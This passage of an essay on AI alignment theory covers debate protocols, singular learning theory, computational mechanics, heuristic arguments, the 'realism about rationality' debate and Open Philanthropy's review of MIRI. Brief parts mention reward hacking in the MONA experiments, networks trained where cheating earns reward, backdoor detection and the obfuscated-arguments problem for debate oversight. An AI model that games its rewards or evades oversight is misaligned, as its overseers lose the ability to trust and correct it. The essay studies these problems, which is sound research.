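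The theorem's guarantee weakens quickly as debates get longer. With $d$ levels of subclaims, it guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$. For five levels, this is 1/4,096 if $\rho$ is 4 and one in a million if $\rho$ is 10. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion when $q$ is 10. UK AISI has asked whether anyone can improve such bounds, and whether a better protocol could restore the counterarguments that this one leaves out.

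An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. Their correction supports the claim that outside specialists can check work that uses borrowed mathematics.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, returned to a single prover because debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Other researchers had proved that no relativizing proof with a single prover can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer a person gives, the verifier must check every answer. Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong. If that fraction is 1%, a verifier facing a prover with limited computing power needs on the order of a hundred checks,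 whether the computation consults people ten thousand times or ten million. This condition resembles stability, so both lines of work suggest that a weak judge can oversee arguments with some redundancy but not arguments in which every step is essential.

Experiments with language models are at an early stage. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models trained by debating copies of themselves helped judges reach the right answer more often. But Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that current models become inaccurate after a few exchanges, while people can debate for hours. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that honest debaters can also do harm by disclosing information in the transcript that they should have kept private.

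Researchers used complexity theory to explain precisely why the original proposal fails. To fix it, they had to replace unlimited debaters with limited ones and add the stability condition, but they built the new proofs largely from existing tools, such as a standard method for learning from a stream of data.

### Singular learning theory

Classical statistics assumes that different parameters give different predictions and that the loss, a measure of a model's error, rises around the best parameters like the sides of a bowl. Neural networks violate both assumptions. Swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the network's output, and if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing a theory of such models, called singular models, in the late 1990s.

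His learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how quickly the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the standard rises. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of parameters whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number that matters much less than $\lambda$. A regular model with $d$ parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so with two parameters it is 1.

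A network that multiplies its input by $x$ and then by $y$, when the right answer is always zero, has a loss proportional to $x^2y^2$. This loss is zero along both axes, and it has $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. When $x$ and $y$ range from −1 to 1, $x^2y^2$ is below 0.0001 on about 5.6% of the square, while the bowl-shaped loss $x^2 + y^2$ is below 0.0001 on less than 0.01% of it. Lowering this threshold a hundredfold makes the region for the bowl a hundred times smaller, but the region for $x^2y^2$ only about seven times smaller. The network has two parameters but behaves like a simpler model.

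Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner with $n$ examples tends to favour the region with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has $\lambda = 5$, and a complex one has $\lambda = 50$ but a loss that is lower by 0.01. With 10,000 examples, the simple solution's extra loss costs 100 and the complex solution's extra complexity costs 414, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples the costs are 1,000 and 518, and it switches. The theory therefore predicts sudden changes in what a model has learned.

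To calculate $\lambda$, Watanabe used resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry that lets mathematicians rewrite a complicated loss in coordinates where it looks like a product of powers. Irving has said that Resolution is named after both this theorem and a method of proof in logic.

Nobody can calculate the coefficient exactly for a large language model. In 2023 Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed estimating a local version around the weights $w^*$ that training has reached. They let the weights wander at random near $w^*$ while the loss pulls them back, and measure how far the loss rises on average:

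$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{n}{\log n}\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with several layers, for which mathematicians know the true value. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues followed the estimate while training a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Its rises and falls divided training into stages that matched changes in what the model could do. The model learned which words often follow each other, then longer phrases, and later how to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. In 2025 Einar Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimates for Pythia, a family of larger language models, closely tracked how far they could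 compress the models.

These measurements are good evidence that the coefficient reflects a real property of trained networks. But Watanabe's theorems describe a Bayesian learner with a large amount of data, while engineers train networks by gradient descent, which changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The theorems don't guarantee that these networks will go through the same stages as the Bayesian learner. The estimates also depend on the settings of the random walk, so comparisons between estimates are more reliable than their absolute values.

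Researchers can tell from a change in the coefficient that a network has reorganized itself, but not whether its new behaviour is safe. UK AISI lists as an open question whether the coefficient can predict when a model will become more or less honest. It also suggests using "susceptibilities", which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the training data, to find what change in the data would produce a particular behaviour. Resolution's founders expect to learn from the theory when to intervene in training, but think they will need other methods, such as debate, to decide what to aim for. They say Timaeus has connected the theory to applications in models with billions of parameters, but concede that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

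### Computational mechanics

The physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics in 1989 to measure how much structure a random process contains. They grouped together all pasts that give the same probabilities for the entire future. Optimal prediction requires only knowing which group the past belongs to.

Predicting a source's later output can require more information than predicting its next symbol. Suppose a source repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but a predictor that forgets the first bit cannot predict the third.

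If the source has hidden states, the predictor can track the probability of each and update it after every symbol. For example, suppose a source has three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits the matching letter 80% of the time and each of the other two letters 10%. A predictor that starts with equal probabilities and sees an "a" should then assign 0.8 to A and 0.1 each to B and C. Each such set of probabilities corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

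In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from a source with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about this source's hidden state form a fractal in the triangle. The researchers found a linear map from the network's internal activations to the triangle that reproduced this fractal, and the match became clearer as training went on. In a second experiment, with the three-bit source, the network's activations distinguished between beliefs even when they led to the same prediction for the next bit.

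This was an impressive success for a borrowed theory, because Shai and colleagues calculated the fractal before they looked for it. Any perfect predictor must carry this information in some form, much as the world-model theorems show that capable agents must have learned how their environment works. But the theory did not require the network to store the beliefs in such a simple geometric form.

Later researchers also had to account for the network itself. Exact updating processes symbols one at a time, but a transformer's attention layers combine information from many earlier symbols in parallel. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues showed that this constraint changes the geometry in the early parts of a network, and predicted the altered patterns.

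In 2026 Shai and colleagues studied networks trained on sources made of several parts. If ten independent parts have three states each, a joint belief about them takes 59,048 numbers, while separate beliefs about each part take 20 in total. The networks represented each part separately, and early in training they did so even when the parts were not quite independent, which made their predictions less accurate. The borrowed theory describes a perfect predictor, so it could not have been used to predict this tendency.

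All these sources were artificial, and the researchers knew their hidden states. Nobody has a similar description of the process that produces human language, so researchers cannot calculate what pattern to look for in a chatbot.

### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looked for an existing theory that could explain why a network behaves as it does, and didn't find one. Its researchers expected full proofs about large networks to be out of reach, but testing a network on examples can miss rare disasters. They hoped for a method between the two, like the informal arguments mathematicians use to decide what is probably true.

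Some pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime, so if the primality of $n$ and $n + 2$ were independent, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 191. But if $n$ is an odd prime, $n + 2$ is also odd, which raises the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3 lowers it to one in 127, and accounting for all larger primes brings it to about one in 145. The same reasoning, applied to every number below a million, predicts about 8,248 pairs, and the actual count is 8,169, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs.

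In this kind of argument, people presume that things are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu wrote in 2022 that mathematicians do this often but had no general theory of it. They proposed to look for a heuristic estimator,

$$G(X \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_k),$$

which would take an exactly defined quantity $X$ and a list of arguments $\pi_i$ and return a best guess. It should respect proofs, and its estimate for $X + Y$ should be the sum of its estimates for $X$ and $Y$. Unlike a proof, an argument could lose its force when someone added another to the list. The three researchers found methods that met some of their requirements but none that met them all.

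One use would be to estimate how often a network does something very rare. If a network fails once in a billion cases, testers who try inputs at random will probably never see the failure. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared several estimation methods on small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the network's activations, as ARC's programme suggests, did better than random testing but worse than importance sampling, an established statistical technique that favours the inputs most likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for this bias.

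ARC has also expressed its hopes as a conjecture in complexity theory. Consider a random reversible circuit that turns 30 bits into 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and roughly 1,024 of them should produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. A circuit where none do is so improbable that there ought to be a reason. According to the computational no-coincidence conjecture, which covers circuits of every size, each such circuit has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and the same program rejects every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits. If the conjecture is false, some striking patterns in neural networks may have no explanation that anyone could verify.

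The 2025 agenda from UK AISI's alignment team listed this conjecture as unsettled. It also listed ARC's question of whether a defender can sometimes efficiently detect a backdoor in a type of function that nobody could efficiently learn from examples.

ARC was still working on very small networks in January 2026, when it released a collection of them called AlgZoo. It challenged other researchers to estimate a 432-parameter network's accuracy from its weights as well as random testing does. In June, Resolution's founders grouped heuristic arguments with agent foundations as agendas with long-horizon goals, although they expected some of the ideas to be useful for language models sooner. They also hoped that people or methods from other areas of complexity theory would settle some of ARC's conjectures.

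## Whether a precise theory of agency exists to be found

Inventing a formalism for agents is most useful if agency follows exact laws. In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called the belief that it does "realism about rationality" and explained why he doubted it. He thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, since human minds and neural networks are both messy. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove theorems about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of its other traits, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings.

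A messy quantity can still have a place in an exact theory. One participant in the debate gave the example of the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. If $z$ is the trait, $w$ is an animal's number of offspring, bars stand for averages, and offspring inherit the trait unchanged, then

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

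Suppose half the birds on an island have 10 mm beaks and raise two chicks each, while the other half have 12 mm beaks and raise three. The covariance between beak length and number of chicks is 0.5. Dividing this by the average number of chicks, 2.5, shows that the average beak grows by 0.2 mm in a generation. The Price equation is exact, but someone has to count the chicks, because no formula predicts their number from beak length. Expected utility theory is similarly exact once someone supplies an agent's beliefs and utilities, but it gives no way to find them in a real brain or neural network.

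### What Ngo's critics defended

*Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page, notes that the people in this debate disagree even about what the debate is. Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, thought Ngo had misdescribed MIRI's position. He considered rationality closer to fitness than to momentum, but biologists still want a theory of evolution, and he wanted a comparable theory of agents. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes him as doubting that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agents and thought safety research was fairly hopeless while that confusion lasted.

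Ngo then restated his objection that people can learn a lot about how something works before they know what it is, as they did when they related voltage, current and resistance without knowing about electrons. He thought MIRI was trying to learn what intelligence is by studying its extreme case, much as Einstein imagined travelling at extreme speeds. He argued that this method fails if the concept makes no sense at the extreme. For example, a perfectly fit animal might live forever and have infinitely many young, but imagining one would probably not have led anyone to discover natural selection.

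Demski replied that much of MIRI's work goes in the opposite direction. In logical induction, researchers start from an ideal reasoner and study what remains when its computing power is limited. Ngo answered that this won't get far if the ideal was incoherent to begin with. Demski replied that Bayesian decision theory, which is even more idealized than AIXI, had already proved useful to gamblers and statisticians.

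Vanessa Kosoy defended a view closer to the one Ngo had attacked. She argued that a general theory can be much simpler than the things it covers. Scientists can explain which shapes continents may take, even though nobody expects a short equation for the coastline of Africa. In her analogy, the human brain is one complicated case, like Africa, and a theory of intelligence would be about all possible minds.

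Someone objected that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they improve. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices by the school method takes about $n^3$ steps, which is a billion when $n$ is 1,000. More complicated methods take about $n^{2.8}$ steps, or 250 million, and far more complicated ones take about $n^{2.4}$, or 16 million, ignoring constant factors. Good reasoning might also consist of ever more intricate tricks. Kosoy replied that either some fairly simple method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible exponent, or the methods become more complicated without limit as they approach it. She expected mathematicians could prove whichever was true.

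Kosoy's answer shows that a problem can have an exact theory even if its best solutions are messy. A theorist might prove how well any learner can do without being able to predict what a particular network will do. Kosoy didn't expect much more than this. She pointed out that any program that predicts an agent perfectly is in effect another copy of that agent, so a general theory could only sort agents by broad properties and show which guarantees are possible.

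Ngo doubted that a precise theory of agency would help with safety. Biologists can prove that species with sexual reproduction adapt faster to new surroundings, but this doesn't help anyone build a better bird. Kosoy preferred the example of cryptography, which might have looked hopelessly messy in the 1960s. Cryptographers can now show that many protocols are secure if a few well-studied conjectures are true. Cryptography is a good precedent for AI systems that people design from the start, as cryptographers design their protocols, but a weaker one for neural networks, whose inner workings come from training.

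Ngo has since come to endorse something very close to the view he criticised. He is looking for a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from parts of a mind to whole groups. He treats an agent as a coalition of cooperating subagents. His change of mind shows that someone can find human minds messy and still think the search worthwhile, though it doesn't show that such a theory exists.

### Theories built on other theories

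Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a theory of rationality would be precise enough for people to build on. A programmer can write `x + y` without thinking about the circuits that do the addition, because those circuits almost never fail. Engineers can therefore build many layers of software on them, up to a search engine. A less precise theory supports only conclusions close to its own subject. For example, the theory of natural selection explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But to find out how an antidepressant works, Shah said, researchers would do better to study animals that have taken it than fitness.

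Precision matters more when a design has many levels, because the chances of failure compound. As an invented example, suppose each of $k$ levels works as its theory predicts with probability $p$, and the design fails if any level does, so it works with probability $p^k$. With ten levels, this is 99% if $p$ is 0.999 but only 11% if $p$ is 0.8. With two levels and $p = 0.8$, it is 64%. MIRI's theories would have to improve machine learning, and the improved machine learning would then have to produce a safe advanced AI. Shah thought, with low confidence, that the theories would always be too imprecise for this.

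The participant who had mentioned the Price equation replied that people have built valuable things from imprecise theories. Management advice has made companies in developing countries more productive, and the founders of the United States used theories of liberty to design its government. Shah counted these as only one level above the theory. The other participant also noted that a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. For example, if three components each fail 10% of the time and the machine uses the majority output, it fails only 2.8% of the time. But this assumes the failures are independent, and if the designers have misunderstood what a goal is, all three may fail together.

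Demski compared the problem to computer security, where experts don't need an exact model of every attacker and instead look for an argument that relies on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions must be about the system people actually build, and a theory of rationality is at least one level away from that. A commenter on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, a 2020 post by Issa Rice, thought that every level loses some accuracy, and that a theory is safe to build on if people know how much, however many levels there are. For example, economists can still use their false model of rational consumers because they have some idea of how wrong it is.

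Shah was more hopeful about conceptual research on machine learning, even though it is also imprecise, because it is directly about the systems people build. His argument therefore favours formalisms close to engineering, as many adapted ones are. The causal analysis behind MONA, for instance, concerns the reward that engineers give a language model in training. But an adapted formalism can also be far from engineering. The off-switch game is as many steps from a trained chatbot as logical induction is.

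He also doubted that MIRI would finish in time to affect real systems. Demski shared this doubt but saw even less hope in doing without the theory. MIRI has since moved away from agent foundations, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) quotes MIRI as "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in the time available.

### Four reasons to want a theory

Some of these arguments didn't address the views they were meant to rebut, because people wanted the theory for different reasons. Rice and Manheim distinguished four arguments for HRAD, MIRI's highly reliable agent design programme.

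| Case for HRAD | What the research must deliver | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Something useful for safety | It may advance AI's capabilities more than its safety |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, exact or not | Other research also clarifies concepts, and inexact ones may not be enough |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up | No such theory exists, or nobody could use it in practice |
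| Prediction | A theory exact enough to forecast roughly what any AI system will do | The same as for precise specification |

The last two cases differ in how many systems the theory must cover. If $P(x)$ means that people can satisfactorily understand and predict how the system $x$ will act, precise specification requires a theory that makes the first of these statements true, while prediction requires the second:

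$$\exists x\, P(x) \qquad\qquad \forall x\, P(x).$$

A theory could achieve the first by describing a single unusual machine, but for the second, the theory must also cover a network that a company trained without understanding how it works.

If no exact theory of rationality exists, the precise specification and prediction cases for HRAD fail, but the deconfusion case does not. Even a rough version of Newton's laws would have made his contemporaries less confused about motion. Demski's stated motive was deconfusion, so Ngo's original essay did not refute his case. Ngo supported such conceptual work but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on logic. Rice and Manheim found that some critics seemed to attribute the prediction case to HRAD's supporters, although no MIRI researcher appeared to have made it. John Wentworth does make it, and considers it enough to justify prioritizing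 HRAD.

The last three cases are arguments for making HRAD the top priority in alignment research. Rice noted that a critic can reject this conclusion either by arguing that other safety research will probably succeed or by rejecting all three cases. One commenter thought Rice had missed another possibility, that HRAD might deserve priority because mainstream researchers neglect it and its results would help with other necessary problems, whether or not it ever produces a complete theory.

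Researchers who adapt existing formalisms can also pursue all four aims. Wei Dai defended decision theory as a way to understand failures caused by flawed decision procedures, an example of incidental utility. Ryan Carey similarly used an assistance game to show what happens if programmers get the sign of a reward wrong. The causal definition of an incentive helps with deconfusion by separating the things an agent would benefit from controlling and those it affects by accident.

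*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) seeks precise specification through a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would have one part that generates causal theories to explain observations and another that uses those theories to answer questions. Ideally, both would follow the rules of Bayesian probability. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) describes a more modest proposal, a provable safety layer that people can use to make an agent switch itself off. The paper relates this layer to established notation and engineering techniques, and calls MIRI's embedded agency agenda "highly speculative" because it depends on first solving long-standing puzzles about self-reference. Both proposals are limited by the mathematics they use. For example, exact Bayesian reasoning is intractable for large problems, so anyone who builds a Scientist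 AI will have to approximate it and show that the approximation is still safe.

Expected utility theory is the usual tool for prediction. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales sets out a simple argument that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility, because otherwise someone could offer them trades that guarantee a loss. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 dollar for each improvement. It starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays again to swap C for B, and pays a third time to get A back, losing 3 dollars and gaining nothing. But a machine that never meets such a trader has no reason to change its preferences. Even if a machine does maximize expected utility, nobody can predict what it will do without knowing what it values. The world-model theorems give a more definite prediction, but only about what a sufficiently competent agent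 must have learned.

If the aim is to better describe the systems people already build, existing formalisms are strong candidates. Inventing a new one has the clearest advantage where existing ones leave out something essential, such as uncertainty about the result of a calculation.

### Dewey's estimates and MIRI's reply

Daniel Dewey assessed HRAD in 2017, when he led technical AI safety work at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying accounts of how an AI should reason and decide, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he doubted that HRAD would help. He understood the research to be aiming for complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully describe some aspect of reasoning and are chosen because they or their consequences are desirable.

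Dewey had found no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoided one, although Solomonoff's theory was more than fifty years old. He could report only that two accomplished machine learning researchers found AIXI a useful source of inspiration. He also suspected that the descriptions would require too much computation, and that approximating them might lose the properties that made them attractive. Even if a network that learns to predict its inputs in some sense approximates Solomonoff's method, knowing this might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

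He put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. After also considering how few AI researchers supported it, he gave a mature version about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems, assuming that others did little alignment research of different kinds. Allowing for that other research lowered the figure to about 10%, which implies that he expected it to make HRAD unnecessary in half the cases where HRAD would have helped. TheHRAD alternative he thought most likely to do this was training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially this, was more promising than HRAD. He still wanted some HRAD research to continue, since few others would fund it and he might be wrong.

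Nate Soares, replying for MIRI, thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as a preference for simple hypotheses and a search through possible moves. His own examples of useful basic theory were the work of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Pearl. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help researchers justify methods in machine learning, much as Bayesian arguments already do.

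Soares wanted this understanding early because he feared that small initial design decisions could make an advanced AI extremely hard to align. He compared them to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. If the marker is missing, a program can run on into whatever comes next in memory, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

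His examples show that AI has benefited from basic theory, but they don't fully answer Dewey, because none of them is a complete description of how an agent should reason and decide. They are also the formalisms that researchers now adapt and borrow, so they are better evidence for the value of theory in general than for inventing new formalisms.

Most systems built since then resemble what Dewey assumed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* describes advanced AI as generally a product of deep learning, as it was in 2017. Companies train chatbots by imitation and then by human feedback (RLHF), which is close to the approach he favoured, and nobody builds them from a complete description of good reasoning. Much of his 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the machine learning of 2017, so by his own reasoning the figure should now be lower.

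In one way, though, training has moved away from what Dewey hoped for. He wanted people to approve the steps of a system's reasoning, but engineers also reward models for results, such as code that passes its tests. He expected some informative failures to appear early, and the reward hacking in the MONA experiments is one. MONA's remedy is to have an overseer approve each step, which is closer to Dewey's programme than to MIRI's.

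The same history also fits MIRI's fears. Soares had said he would be less worried if people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable machine. Engineers have since built much more capable machines without that understanding, and much of the machines' reasoning happens inside networks that engineers can't fully interpret. This makes HRAD harder to apply, but it doesn't show that the understanding is unnecessary.

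### What would count as evidence now

Researchers can test whether agency has useful laws by checking whether a theory predicts trained networks' behavior better than a rough description does. Rice and Manheim quote Wentworth's comparison with statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest. Similarly, engineers know every weight in a network and can run it on any input, but they have no short calculation that predicts how it will behave in situations they haven't tried.

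A fair test would fix the rough description in advance. Suppose researchers train ten networks on tasks where cheating earns reward, and five learn to cheat. If the rough description is that about half of such networks cheat, it gives each one a 50% probability of cheating. Its average squared error, called the Brier score, is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If a theory of agency gave 90% to each network that went on to cheat and 10% to each of the others, its score would be 0.01. Even an elegant theory would add nothing to what people already knew about these networks if it scored no better than 0.25.

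In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes the usual scientific standard, by which a correct prediction about something nobody has yet observed validates a theory. Shai and colleagues came close to meeting this standard when they calculated a fractal pattern before finding it inside a network. But they borrowed the theory they used, and it concerns how a network predicts symbols, not how it pursues goals. One commenter compared Altair's field to string theory, because both study extreme cases that nobody can observe and make no testable predictions about existing systems. Altair replied that he does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. That is hard to reconcile with his view that he doesn't need experiments. The commenter asked to see such predictions because he knew of none.

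A theory meant for precise specification needs a different test, which is to build a system with it and see whether that system avoids a problem that ordinary ones have. Dewey said in 2017 that attempts to apply complete axiomatic descriptions to real systems were the thing most likely to raise his estimate. The infra-Bayesian learner of 2026 is an early attempt of this kind, although its main task was to choose between two options.

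## What the verdicts of outside experts show

Hardly anyone has tested a theory of agency on a real system, so funders have had to rely on expert opinion. Researchers who adapt existing formalisms regard review by specialists as a safeguard. Those who invent new ones reply that nobody can yet judge a new field by the standards of an old one. The best-documented example of such a review is the one Open Philanthropy organised of MIRI's research in 2016.

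### Five results and their reviewers

MIRI submitted five results from the previous eighteen months, all part of HRAD. One concerned proof-checking software that reasons about itself. The other four concerned logical uncertainty: a draft by Kosoy on approximate answers to hard computations, the papers *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to see what additional researchers might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Paul Christiano, one of its advisors, might have helped with.

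The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Each of the four written papers received one or two outside reviews and two reviews from the foundation's technical advisors (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed logical induction, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

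Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The advisors largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

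Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Its reasons included doubt about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in drawing attention to alignment, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. The size of the grant is therefore a poor measure of anyone's opinion of the mathematics.

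### What the reviewers could judge

The exception to the lukewarm verdict was Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on self-reasoning software. Suppose a program may install a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe, and each new version must follow the same rule. Because of Gödel's results, the program cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Fallenstein and Kumar let each version make a slightly stronger assumption than its successor about how many enormous infinite sets of a certain kind exist. If the successor can prove a statement by assuming $n$ of these sets, the present version can accept the statement by assuming $n + 1$. A program that starts with a larger $n$ can support a longer chain of successors.

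In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer of one paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One of the foundation's own advisors thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it was helpful. Another advisor rated the paper about as promising as other safety research.

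The paper on delays is about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. A reviewer who knew the literature on online learning found gaps in the main proof, pointed out work the paper had missed or misdescribed, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, agreed that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor published clarifications. People who favor adapting existing formalisms value outside review because it catches problems like these.

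The same reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used a standard method that weights forecasters by their past success. Soares answered that the paper contained an example on which that method fails. In a simplified version, a fair coin is tossed once for each block of rounds, and the result applies to every round in the block but is revealed only when the block ends. The blocks last 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and so on. One forecaster is always certain of heads, another is always certain of tails, and a third always says 50%. If the coin for the 1,000-round block lands heads, then by the end of that block the first forecaster has been right in at least 1,000 of 1,111 rounds, so its total squared error is at most 111, compared with about 278 for the third. The standard method therefore gives the first forecaster almost all the weight for the next 10,000 rounds, though the next toss is as likely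 to land tails as heads. The best forecast is 50%, which MIRI's algorithm eventually learns to give.

The reviewer's expertise was reliable for finding errors in the proof but not for judging which tool suited this unusual problem. However, the reviewer had only asked for an explanation in case the standard method failed. Soares also conceded that MIRI's notation was stranger than it needed to be.

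The reviews of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out weaknesses similar to those later found in the logical inductor. One reviewer observed that the algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. If it took $2^{2^n}$ steps, for example, it would need about 4 billion for $n = 5$ and 18 billion billion for $n = 6$. Someone who stopped it early would also have no assurance that its answer was close to the final one. Soares replied that the existing ideals of inductive reasoning couldn't be computed at all, so a computable one was progress.

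Soares thought neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on delays was especially compelling by itself. The first gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, and the second a way to learn statistical patterns among them. The simplest methods for these two tasks conflicted, and logical induction came out of the attempt to combine them. An advisor who was otherwise unenthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence* noticed the conflict and could imagine it leading to something more exciting. So a careful reader could see some promise in the unfinished work, but the reviewers mostly assessed the papers one at a time.

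### Reviews that MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated the chance that outside reviewers would call each written paper "good".

| Paper | Soares's estimate | Outside reviewers' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reasoning software | 10% | Admiring |
| Kosoy's draft | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Learning with delays | 8% | Unimpressed, with gaps found in the proof |

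He correctly predicted that there would be little enthusiasm and that people would accuse the paper on delays of ignoring obvious simplifications. But he gave the most admired written paper only a 10% chance, and he had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

MIRI had also warned that reviewers without time for long discussions would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, a lukewarm review is only weak evidence against a formalism. Suppose reviewers are lukewarm about 70% of important new formalisms and 90% of unimportant ones. A funder who thinks a formalism has a 50% chance of being important should lower this to $0.7/(0.7 + 0.9)$, or about 44%, after a lukewarm review, and raise it to $0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75\%$ after an enthusiastic one. Inventors can fairly use this argument to discount a few lukewarm reviews,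 but not a long run of them. With these numbers, eight independent lukewarm reviews would lower the funder's estimate to about 12%.

### The grant of 2017

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the previous grant but still less than the sum it had decided against in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the main change was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*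 (2017) quotes the same explanation.

Most of the advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical about the research, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It said it wouldn't generally make such a large grant because of one review, and that it also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and unusual perspective.

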